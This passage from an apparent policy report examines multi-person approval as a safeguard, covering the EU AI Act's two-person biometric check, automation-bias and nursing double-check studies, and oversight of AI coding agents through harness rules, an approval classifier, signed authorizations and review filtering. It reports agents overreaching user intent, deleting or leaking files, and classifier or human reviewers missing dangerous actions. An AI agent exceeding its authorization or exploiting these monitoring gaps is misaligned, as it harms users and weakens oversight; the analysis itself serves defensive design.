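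Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the giant data centers that companies planned to build before 2030. They thought an outside project with a budget of $10 million to $100 million could produce a working version for leading chips. If that version fitted easily into existing machines, deployment would take two to four years, so a project started in April 2025, when they wrote, would reach deployment between 2027 and 2029. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait until chip designers built the system into new products.

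## The European Union's two-person check on biometric identification, and what studies of second checkers found

The European Union has put a two-person rule for AI into law, although it will not apply until December 2027. When an AI system matches a face or other bodily feature to a particular person, two people must check the match before anyone acts on it, because a false match can get an innocent person stopped or arrested. The rule governs what people do with the system's output and does not protect model weights or control training runs.

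The EU's two-person check assumes that a second person will catch some of the mistakes the first one misses. Every approval scheme described so far makes the same assumption, and psychologists and hospital researchers have tested it.

### What Article 14(5) requires

The rule is in Article 14(5) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Under the current text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organization using a biometric identification system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The system's maker must either build in measures that ensure this or specify measures for the organization to carry out.

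The rule covers only remote biometric identification. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines this as identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with a reference database. The European Commission's example is software that compares a picture from a security camera with an indexed collection of pictures from the internet. The rule does not cover a camera that looks for banned fans at a stadium entrance if people have to step in front of it to get in, or a system that only checks whether someone is who they claim to be.

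The preamble also allows the two reviewers to work for the same organization, and one of them may be the person operating the system. It adds that the rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and that automatically logging the two verifications could be sufficient (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

Article 14(5) does not limit how many people may review a match or specify what happens if one reviewer confirms it and another rejects it. Suppose each reviewer independently confirms a false match with probability 0.1. A fixed pair would let through 1 percent of false matches. An organization that could consult up to five reviewers until two confirmed the match would let through about 8 percent.

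The two-person requirement also has a large exception, for systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. Police forces and border agencies must follow the rule unless a law exempts them. But these are the bodies most likely to detain or deport someone because of a match, and a national parliament could exempt its own police.

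The rule was due to apply from August 2026. Euronews (2025) reported that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set the date for this class of system at December 2, 2027. The regulation attributes the delay partly to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements that were not ready in time.

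For systems already in use on that date, the requirements will apply only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. A private company that installs a system in 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it for years without a second reviewer.

### Two people watching one machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It leads to errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, in which they follow the machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Article 14(5) is aimed at errors of commission, since the reviewers see only the matches that the system reports and cannot catch a person it failed to recognize.

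Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a partner protects people against this bias in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). The detailed numbers come from Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA that appears to describe the same experiment. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep it on target while watching four gauges and a map. A computer aid told them when to respond to an event. The experimenters told the students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but the gauges and map never did.

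The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Having a partner did not significantly change either number.

If two people working independently each followed 54 percent of the wrong instructions, the average here, both would follow the same one about 29 percent of the time. A pair in which either member could stop the other would then follow fewer than two of the six wrong instructions. The study measured no such benefit in real pairs, though it might have missed a small one. The second student also had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, but both students could see the accurate gauges and had been told to monitor them.

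Training did somewhat better. Students who had learned about automation bias followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not significantly help, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. The AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to enable the systems' overseers to remain aware of automation bias. On this evidence, that provision could reduce false matches at least as much as the requirement for a second person. But the training did not reduce errors of omission. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts and teams as well as novices and individuals.

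The aid was still useful overall. In a separate experiment with 80 students, Skitka found that those with an aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid did not announce, while those without one missed 0.18 of the same six. But the students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of all 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. A machine can reduce the total number of mistakes while making people worse at catching the ones that remain, which a second reviewer is supposed to catch.

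### Double checks in a children's hospital

Hospitals have used trained staff as second checkers for decades, in work where mistakes have real consequences. At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers followed 298 nurses in 2016 as they gave 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check most medicines. The two nurses were not supposed to share details beforehand, so that the first would not pass a mistake on to the second. The policy included a flow chart of what each nurse should do.

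The nurses rarely checked independently. Of the 3,563 doses that required a double check, 36 (1 percent) received an independent check. For another 92.5 percent, the second nurse checked only after the first had shared information such as the name of the drug. The remaining 6.5 percent had an incomplete check or none.

Error rates were almost the same with a second nurse as without one, at 72 and 71 per 100 doses. The rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except mistakes in timing. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, they estimated that a double check lowered the odds of an error by 11 percent. The uncertainty ranged from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Only 36 of the checks were independent, too few to show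 whether independence would have helped.

Voluntary checks had better results. Nurses asked a colleague to check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which policy did not require a check. There were 29 errors per 100 doses with these checks and 37 without, and the difference remained significant after adjustment. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, perhaps because they were unsure and wanted a real answer. But nurses who were not doing another task at the same time were also more likely to ask, and they may have been more careful anyway.

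Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. The researchers estimated that the checks used 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year. An organization that had to review thousands of face matches under Article 14(5) would face the same pressure to speed up, and the preamble's warning against unnecessary burden might encourage it to do so.

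Other hospital studies also found few independent checks, or checks that missed errors. *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication administration* (Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy, 2014) found that nurses at another children's hospital independently checked only 30 percent of doses. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were made before the double check, and all of them reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error.

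The results of a small randomized trial, which used a simulated emergency with planted mistakes, were more favorable to second checkers. Of the 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check, 7 found the mistakes, compared with 2 of the 22 pairs assigned to single-check. The second check appears to have helped, but two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the mistakes.

### Looking without seeing

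People may put in less effort in a team than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. It is more likely when nobody can tell who contributed what, or when a partner seems to be doing the job well. A reliable AI system could likewise lead its reviewers to put in less effort.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this with 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Half of the students believed that a robot arm had inspected the boards first and marked the defects it found. The others searched unmarked images alone. The robot actually inspected nothing, and the experimenters had placed the marks. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session but left out five defects in the last quarter.

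Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while those following the robot found 3.3. Both groups uncovered nearly all of each image, spent about the same time looking, and reported similar effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students following the robot kept up the physical routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. A supervisor who timed reviewers or tracked their mouse movements would not have detected the problem.

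But the loafing did not cancel out the benefit of having two inspectors. The last quarter of the session contained 24 defects. The robot marked 19 of them, and if students left those marks in place, the two together found about 22. A student working alone found about 19, or 80 percent. The pair did better because the supposed robot was very reliable, even though the student added less than expected.

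### A second look with and without the first verdict

Neither of these experiments had two people separately checking a machine's conclusion, and there seems to be no published test of the arrangement in Article 14(5). The closest recent evidence comes from pairs of people working without an AI system. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) compared second inspectors who knew what the first had found with second inspectors who did not.

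The task imitated the reading of breast X-rays. Participants searched 320 grainy images for a rotated letter E while ignoring the letter F, and only a tenth of the images contained a target. In the first experiment, with 60 participants, second inspectors could not see the first inspector's results. In the second, with 57, they saw marks they believed came from their partner. These marks were correct for three-quarters of the session and then stopped appearing, as if the partner had become tired.

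The table shows the share of targets that participants found. The figures cover the whole session in the blind experiment but only the last quarter in the other experiment, when the marks had stopped.

| Who inspected | Second inspector worked blind | Second inspector saw the first one's marks |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 40% | 36% |
| First inspector | 50% | 44% |
| Second inspector | 46% | 34% |
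| Both inspectors combined | 71% | 67% |

The pairs did much better than individuals in both experiments. Two people who each independently found 40 percent of the targets would together find 64 percent (1 − 0.6²), and the blind pairs found slightly more than that. They also raised more false alarms, averaging 3 in 320 images compared with 1.6 for someone working alone.

Blind second inspectors showed no sign of loafing. Those who saw the first inspector's marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. They did not find significantly fewer targets than people working alone, so this experiment is only weak evidence that seeing the first verdict is harmful. The effect was larger in an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, in which people did three jobs at once. Second checkers in that experiment checked much less if they could see a reliable partner's ratings,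 but not if they worked blind.

The good results for pairs depend on how Cymek formed them. The participants' computers were not connected, and Cymek combined the answers of first and second inspectors afterwards, so nobody could defer to a more senior colleague or persuade a partner to remove a correct mark. The marks that second inspectors saw were always correct, though some were missing. The experiment therefore did not test the mistake that matters most for Article 14(5), where a second reviewer agrees to a false match because the first has already confirmed it.

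### What "separately" requires

The word "separately" in Article 14(5) requires each person to verify the match themselves, so one person cannot check it while the other simply signs. Two people who look at a screen together and give a joint answer would probably not comply either. But the text does not explicitly forbid the second reviewer from knowing the first one's verdict. A second reviewer who saw it and then re-examined the images from scratch could plausibly meet the requirement.

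A blind second look fits the purpose of the rule better, and software could enforce it by hiding each reviewer's answer until both have submitted. This would cost almost nothing and would not rely on people following instructions, which the Sydney nurses mostly failed to do. The organization would also learn how often its reviewers disagreed. If they never disagreed over thousands of matches, either the system was remarkably accurate or the reviewers were not really checking.

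A log that recorded only two names and two confirmations would not reveal this. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a review of hospital research, warns that a documented check may not have been independent or attentive. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe the regulator's dilemma between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take a lot of resources.

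Airport baggage scanners occasionally insert a fake image of a weapon, which keeps screeners alert to threats they almost never see. An organization using face recognition could run a similar, fairly inexpensive test by inserting known false matches and counting how many get past one reviewer and how many get past both. The number that get past both would directly measure the protection the two-person rule provides.

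Even reviewers who can't see each other's decisions both know that the system has declared a match, and they usually see the same two photographs, chosen by the same software. If the photographs show two people who look very alike, both reviewers may make the same mistake. One misleading display can fool every approver who relies on it, as it did in the Bybit theft of 2025. Showing each reviewer several similar faces, without indicating which one the system chose, could reduce this problem. A reviewer who then picked the same face as the system would provide more independent evidence than one who agreed with a suggestion.

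### How more guards can mean less security

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in 2004 that adding guards to nuclear sites can make the sites less secure. Hiring more guards had seemed an obvious precaution after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Sagan pointed out that the usual calculation treats guards as independent parts of a machine, but people change their behavior when they know someone else is also on guard.

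Adding guards can lead to shirking, or social loafing, in which a guard who hears a noise assumes that a colleague will investigate. It can also lead to overcompensation, in which an organization takes bigger risks because it feels better protected. A third danger is that the extra guards may introduce a common-cause failure. The most worrying case is a guard who works for the thieves, because a larger force is more likely to include one, as is a larger pool of custodians. For example, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984.

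The argument about insiders is weaker for an approval rule than for a guard force. Each guard may have a weapon and a way in, so a single corrupt guard can do great damage. If two approvals are required, a corrupt second approver cannot authorize anything alone. Adding a second approver creates a new insider risk only if the job comes with access to something valuable, such as the weights or a database of faces.

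Shirking and overcompensation apply more directly. Shirking is much more dangerous when reviewers also copy each other. Suppose that a reviewer working alone confirms 10 percent of false matches, but relaxes when given a partner and confirms 15 percent. If the partner sees these verdicts and goes along with 80 percent of the mistakes, the pair confirms 12 percent of false matches, which is worse than the first reviewer working alone. If the partner does not see the verdicts, is just as careless and makes independent mistakes, the pair confirms only about 2 percent. In that case, each reviewer's error rate would have to more than triple from the original 10 percent before adding a second reviewer did harm.

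Overcompensation can increase harm even if the reviewers do their jobs well. A police force that trusts its two-person check might set its software to report weaker matches. If the original setting produced 100 false matches and a single reviewer confirmed 10 percent of them, 10 innocent people would be affected. If the new setting produced 300 false matches and a pair of reviewers confirmed only 4 percent, 12 would be affected. Studies that give all reviewers the same images cannot detect this effect, because it results from decisions the organization makes before any reviewer sees a match.

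Sagan identified ways redundancy can fail, but did not show that it usually does. Cymek's pairs found far more targets than individuals did, even though they put in somewhat less effort. Skitka's pairs did not do measurably better than individuals, and in Sydney the required checks had no clear benefit. In those two cases the checkers mostly worked side by side or passed information to each other, while Cymek's participants could not talk. The tasks also differed in many other ways, so this comparison supports independent checking but does not prove that independence explains the results.

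### Rare and grave decisions

Laboratory tasks need frequent mistakes so that researchers can count them. Cymek and colleagues gave 42 people five unmarked defects each, for a total of 210 chances to miss one. That is enough to distinguish detection rates of 85 and 66 percent, but not to show whether a pair of key holders would wrongly approve one request in 10,000. Even with no failures, a researcher would need about 30,000 independent trials to be 95 percent confident that the rate was below one in 10,000.

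The stakes are also different. Missing a letter E harms nobody, so someone deciding whether to release a model's weights or arrest a suspect may be much more careful than the students were, and the experiments could be too pessimistic about second checkers. But laboratory participants know they are being studied, and Cymek and colleagues suspect that this makes loafing milder there than at work. A real approver may have spent years confirming requests that were nearly all legitimate, which encourages approval fatigue, and may have a manager waiting for the answer. An experiment lasting an hour or two cannot reproduce either pressure.

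Nurses make grave decisions too, but they check medicines many times a day, while a missile crew may never receive a real launch order. Researchers therefore cannot observe enough real orders to measure how well the second officer's check works. Drills can test whether officers follow the procedure, but officers who know an order is a drill do not face the same decision.

None of these experiments included a participant trying to deceive the others. They measured honest mistakes, but the rules protecting model weights also have to stop theft. A dishonest requester would choose a busy moment and a trusting colleague, and prepare a convincing explanation. A second person who catches a third of accidental errors might catch far fewer deliberate ones. But having to involve a colleague may deter some people from trying, and an experiment that counts missed defects cannot measure that benefit.

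## Approval of actions by AI agents

An AI agent works in small steps and can run hundreds of commands in one session, so a person supervising it may have to check actions far more often than the nurses in Sydney checked medicines. An approval rule for agents must therefore specify which actions a person reviews, as well as how many people must agree.

### How an action reaches a person

An AI model can run a command or send an email only by writing a request, or "tool call", that a separate program called a harness carries out. The harness can first compare the request with fixed rules, which allow the action, block it or make it wait for a person's approval. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, compared six major harnesses for coding agents and found that three came with more than 100 rules for commands.

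Fixed rules are fast and predictable, but the same action can be right for one task and wrong for another. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a system that takes the task into account. The system always blocks some actions, such as deleting a company's main database. It normally allows others, but blocks them when they do not fit what the user asked for. A third group is normally blocked but allowed if the user clearly wanted the action, such as deleting records after a request to clean up test data. If the system cannot tell, it suspends the action until it has more information or a person decides.

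Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding tool, uses fixed rules and a classifier to decide which actions go ahead. Actions that only read or search go ahead at once, as do most actions that the user has specifically allowed. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the developer can review and reverse them. Everything else goes to the classifier, a second AI model that judges whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something it should block.

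When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic made this mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, so the classifier has replaced the human approver for most of the actions agents take for them.

### What several approvers would add

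The person who approves an agent's action is usually the one who gave it the task. Requiring a second person's approval would help protect against a careless or dishonest user, as two-party control does for model weights. The service that receives the request, such as a bank, should be able to check who approved it. Otherwise anyone who controls the agent's harness can ignore the rule.

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) presents the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which creates a signed record of what a person authorized. The record, called a token, names the person, describes the task and expires after 24 hours by default. When one agent hands work to another, the protocol adds a signed entry to the token. Anyone with the right public key can check the whole chain of entries without contacting a central server.

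Version 0.1 supports joint approval in sequence. For example, Alice issues a token, Bob issues a second one that refers to hers, and the recipient checks both. Dalugoda plans to add M-of-N (also called k-of-n threshold) signatures in version 0.2. Any two of three people could then approve a request, in any order.

Asking everyone at once would save time. Suppose each person's response time is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 minutes. Asking two people in sequence then takes an hour on average. If three people receive the request together and any two are enough, the first response arrives after an average of 10 minutes (30/3) and the second 15 minutes later (30/2), for a total of 25 minutes. Simultaneous requests also make it possible to hide each person's answer from the others, whereas in version 0.1 Bob's token has to refer to Alice's approval.

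The protocol only records authorization. It does not check whether an agent's action matches the task in the token. The receiving service still has to refuse any action that comes without two tokens.

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a stronger link between an approval and an action. For example, when an agent tries to publish software, a program called an authenticator, which runs separately from the agent, first checks a "mandate", a signed statement of which services the agent may use, what it may do there and when its permission ends. If the mandate lists publishing as high-risk, the authenticator sends a summary of the action to a named person's phone. The person approves by signing with a passkey, a private key that can stay inside the phone's secure hardware, where the agent cannot reach it. The signature covers only that action, and the publishing service checks it before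 publishing the software.

Ganesan requires one person's approval and explicitly excludes the case of an approver who knowingly approves something harmful. A service could address that case by requiring two people to sign the same action, although an error in the summary they both read could mislead both of them.

| Part | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed record of one person's authorization | Working software (HDP version 0.1) |
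| Joint approval, one person after another | Specified in HDP version 0.1 |
| M-of-N approval in any order | Planned for HDP version 0.2 |
| One person's approval of each high-risk action with a passkey | Designed but not built (Agent Authenticator) |
| Several people's approval of one action with passkeys | Not part of either design |

### How well one person reviews an agent

If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a person who approves everything is right 99.9 percent of the time and finishes sooner, which encourages approval fatigue. Consistent with this, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, up from 93 percent in the company's earlier article. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue.

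To measure carelessness directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers. The testers knew it was a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5 percent did after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

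The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so developers guarding their own projects may be more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make the classifier the default. But the gap between the testers and the classifier is very large. If each person independently catches 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, two people catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25 percent, and matching the classifier would take about 15 people.

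A person who approves commands reflexively also adds little protection as a second approver after a classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Combining the classifier with human approval would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through from 11.0 percent to 10.4 percent.

The classifier did worse on real cases. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 percent of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. When it missed one, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems.

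### Users who switch approval off

To study coding agents outside experiments, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dating from February 2024 to March 2026, about agents that damaged or leaked files or could have done so. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. They labeled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and reviewed its work.

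Problems with human review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, approval was automatic, often because the user had chosen to let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not tell the user enough, for example by showing a routine-looking command that ran a script but not what the script would do. Some reports had both problems.

Public reports are not a random sample, and people rarely report the disasters that an approval prompt prevented, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often human review fails. The 80 reports of automatic approval are better evidence that users abandon review than that they do it badly. Requiring a second approver for each command would tempt users even more to switch approval off. An organization could instead require a second person's agreement to switch it off. That decision is rare and has large consequences, so a two-person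 rule suits it much better than it suits a stream of commands.

### Users who approve too much

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people supervise AI agents better when they set rules in advance. In August 2026, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 overreached, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was traveling.

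One group of participants approved or denied every action. In another group, an AI model allowed some actions and asked the participant about the rest. The last group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the participant was asked |
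|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| AI model decides when to ask | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| Participant sets rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The participants who set rules had the weakest protection, but they felt no less in control than the other groups. Their assistant carried out 148 overreaching actions. They had approved 133 of these when it asked, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. Only 10 of the 35 chose "never" for private data, although that rule would have blocked two overreaching actions without affecting any necessary one.

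Yan's experiment can't show why the rule-setters approved actions so often. Those who chose "never" for an action were not asked about it, so the people who did answer the prompts may have been more permissive. But this doesn't account for the whole difference, because the rule-setters blocked fewer actions even counting those stopped by their "never" rules.

The study has other limits. The simulation had no real consequences, and Yan added some participants to the rule-setting group without random assignment, though the original random sample gave a similar result. Overreach was not always harmful. One of the seven actions was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88 percent of those who reviewed every action approved. Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, which was probably too short for much approval fatigue, and people who saw 18 prompts did at least as well as those who saw 10.

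These results suggest how much a second approver could help ordinary users. Among people who reviewed every action, the average approval rate for overreaching actions was 40 percent. If two such people decided independently, both would approve about 20 percent of these actions, so requiring a second approval would halve the number that went ahead. This estimate comes from squaring the approval rate for each action and then averaging. It is higher than 0.4², or 16 percent, because the rates varied from 21 percent for the public post to 88 percent for the airport call. A second approver would help least with actions that look harmless to nearly everyone.

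### When there are too many actions to review

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each propose 50 consequential actions a day, and two people each spend one minute reviewing every action. Reviewing all 50,000 actions would take about 1,667 hours a day, or about 208 eight-hour shifts. Fifty actions a day is a modest assumption, since Errico says that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways systems of many agents can fail.

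A filter that sends people one in a thousand of the day's 50,000 actions would reduce their work to 50 reviews taking 100 minutes in total, but the filter alone would decide the other 49,950. If 50 of the day's actions were harmful, people would see them all only if the filter selected exactly those 50.

Real filters miss some harmful actions and flag some harmless ones. Anthropic's earlier article gives error rates for a cautious first stage and for the full classifier, whose second stage rechecks what the first flags. The table applies those rates to the same 50,000 actions, again assuming that 50 are harmful.

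| Filter | Actions sent to the two reviewers | Review time a day | Harmful actions nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 1,667 hours | 0 |
| Cautious first stage only | 4,292 | 143 hours | 3.3 |
| Both stages | 241 | 8 hours | 8.5 |

These figures are only a rough guide because they come from coding work at one company and a small number of real overreaching actions. They do show that filtering actions to save reviewers' time leaves some harmful ones unreviewed. Adding a third reviewer after the full filter would not catch the eight or nine harmful actions that never reach a person. Such a company could truthfully say that two people approve every action its filter flags, but not that two people approve every consequential action.

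The filter may also make human review more effective. On these assumptions, about 17 percent of the actions it passes on would be harmful, compared with 0.1 percent of all actions. Reviewers who regularly find something wrong have more reason to keep checking carefully.

### Sorting actions by reversibility and harm

A company can also reduce the number of reviews by requiring human approval only for actions that are hard to undo. The working draft *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) sorts the actions of financial agents into 12 classes, largely by reversibility, and leaves firms and regulators to decide which controls to require. The table groups these classes and adds one possible approval rule for each group.

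| Kind of action | Can anyone undo it? | Possible approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or analyzing data | It changes nothing | None, unless the data is sensitive |
| Drafting, recommending or writing internal notes | Yes | None |
| Merging code, closing a case or blocking a card | Partly | One person, or a delay during which someone can cancel |
| Writing to a customer or publishing | Rarely | One person |
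| Moving funds or filing with a regulator | No | Two people |
| Changing permissions or creating more agents | Often not, and it can increase what agents are able to do | Two people |

If 2 percent of the 50,000 daily actions fell into the last two groups, having two people spend five minutes each on every such action would take about 167 person-hours, or 21 shifts. That is a tenth of the time needed for two people to spend one minute each on all 50,000.

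Reversibility is not a sufficient test. A five-dollar payment may be irreversible but unimportant, while reading a file that contains a password can't be undone and can do serious damage. Hsu and colleagues therefore also record how sensitive an agent's data is and how many people its actions could affect.

Better software can make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. The user reviews the combined result at the end instead of approving each command, though YoloFS still asks before the agent reads sensitive files. In 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with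 fewer interruptions. But YoloFS cannot undo a payment or an email, because these take effect outside the file system.

For reversible actions, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel the action before it runs, or a chance to undo it afterwards. Like the one-vote timer for missiles, a countdown protects only if somebody is watching, so it suits actions whose failure would be merely a nuisance.

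### Approving a plan or a budget

A person can approve an agent's overall plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. They evidently read plans more critically, perhaps because a plan is easier to relate to what they want. But a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy, and Anthropic hasn't published a test of how often people notice a dangerous one.

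If each of the 1,000 agents worked from one plan a day, having two people spend five minutes each on every plan would take 167 person-hours a day. Reviewing plans rather than individual actions saves time only while agents keep to their plans. Software has to compare each step with the approved plan and request approval again when the agent departs from it, which makes the software another filter on what people review.

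Budgets are easier for a machine to enforce. Ganesan's mandate limits an agent to certain services and actions for a certain time, and a company could add a spending limit. That limit has to apply to all the agents together. Two approvers might reasonably let one agent spend $500 a day without asking, but 1,000 agents with the same permission could spend $500,000 a day. The same problem arises when an agent creates others. Ganesan forbids an agent from giving another broader permissions than its own, but ten agents with identical limits could still spend ten times as much as one unless they shared a running total.

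### Limits on reviewers' load and planted tests

Anthropic's experiment supports limiting how many requests one person reviews, since testers did much worse after 50 prompts, but it did not test such a limit. A limit might keep reviewers from getting worse during a session, but it would not fix poor performance early on, when testers already missed 83 percent of the dangerous commands.

With a limit of 50 reviews per person a day, two approvals for each of 50,000 daily actions would take 2,000 reviewers. After a filter as accurate as Anthropic's two-stage one, about ten would be enough. Such a limit is therefore practical only when combined with filtering or sorting. A company also has to decide what happens when every reviewer has reached the limit. Holding the remaining actions until the next day would stop some legitimate work, but letting them go ahead automatically would mean that actions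 have no second approver on the busiest days.

Planted tests can show whether reviewers are paying attention, as fake weapons do for airport screeners. Hsu and colleagues propose occasionally inserting an incorrect action and intercepting it if the reviewer approves it. They would also examine how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject an agent's proposals. If approval turns out to be reflexive, the agent would no longer be classified as one whose material actions a person approves, regardless of its settings. This would give a company a reason to fix the problem before an accident, though Hsu and colleagues have not yet reported trying it.

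A company would need about 300 tests without a failure to be 95 percent confident that its approvers wrongly pass no more than 1 percent of bad actions. Ten pairs of approvers, each facing one test a week, would take 30 weeks to reach that number. The results would measure the pairs as a group, so one careless pair might go unnoticed. Testing would reveal a very weak pair much sooner, since a pair that misses half of its tests will probably fail one within two weeks.

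### Harm spread over small steps

Any method that judges actions one at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. In Errico's example, an agent reads customers' personal data and then emails someone outside the company. The agent may have permission for each action, but the two together can be a data breach.

An honest mistake can take the same form. Suppose a company asks an agent to reduce storage costs. The agent shortens how long the company keeps backups from 90 days to seven, removes a second copy of an old database, and a week later deletes the original, which nobody seems to be using. Each request looks routine, and the first two leave the original intact, but by the time of the third, there is no other copy to restore.

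Several agents can also share the steps. Hsu and colleagues describe one agent retrieving data, another preparing a transaction and a third submitting it, so that together they do something none of them could do alone. They propose testing such a system as a whole and recording where a control could interrupt the chain. In Errico's specification, the approval system keeps a record of the session, including the user's original request, earlier actions and the data the agent has seen. In the storage example, the request to delete the original could then show that the backups had expired, but only if the record covered the whole week and every agent involved.

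Small risks also add up. A reviewer would reasonably approve an action with a one-in-100,000 chance of causing serious harm. But if agents take 50,000 such actions a day, the company should expect serious harm every two days on average. Because each approval is reasonable on its own, preventing this requires someone responsible for all the agents to set a limit on their total risk.

Sharing the work among many reviewers makes combinations of requests harder to notice. If each of the three storage requests goes to one of 20 reviewers at random, the chance that the same person sees all three is 1/20 × 1/20, or one in 400. A company could instead send every request from one task to the same two people, who would know the task's history. But a fixed pair is easier to corrupt than one chosen at random, and has more time to grow used to an agent that has never done anything wrong. One compromise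 is to keep one approver for the whole task and choose the other at random for each request, giving them a summary of what the agent has already done.

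## The Bybit theft of 2025, when several signers approved the wrong transaction

People who approve an AI agent's actions usually see a description of each action on a screen, and if that description is wrong, they may approve something they didn't intend to. In February 2025, several people at Bybit, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, approved a transaction that looked like a routine transfer but gave thieves control of about $1.5 billion.

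The theft was a large and unusually well-documented test of using several key holders to guard a digital asset. As with model weights, the owner could not simply take the asset back once it had moved. Outsiders could study the theft because a public ledger recorded the transactions and anyone could access the altered website code, whereas an AI developer that lost its weights might publish nothing.

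Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and moved some to an online hot wallet as needed. A program on the Ethereum blockchain controlled the cold wallet and carried out any instruction with enough signatures. At least three were required, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The signers reviewed transfers on a website run by Safe, an outside company.

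### What the signers saw and what they signed

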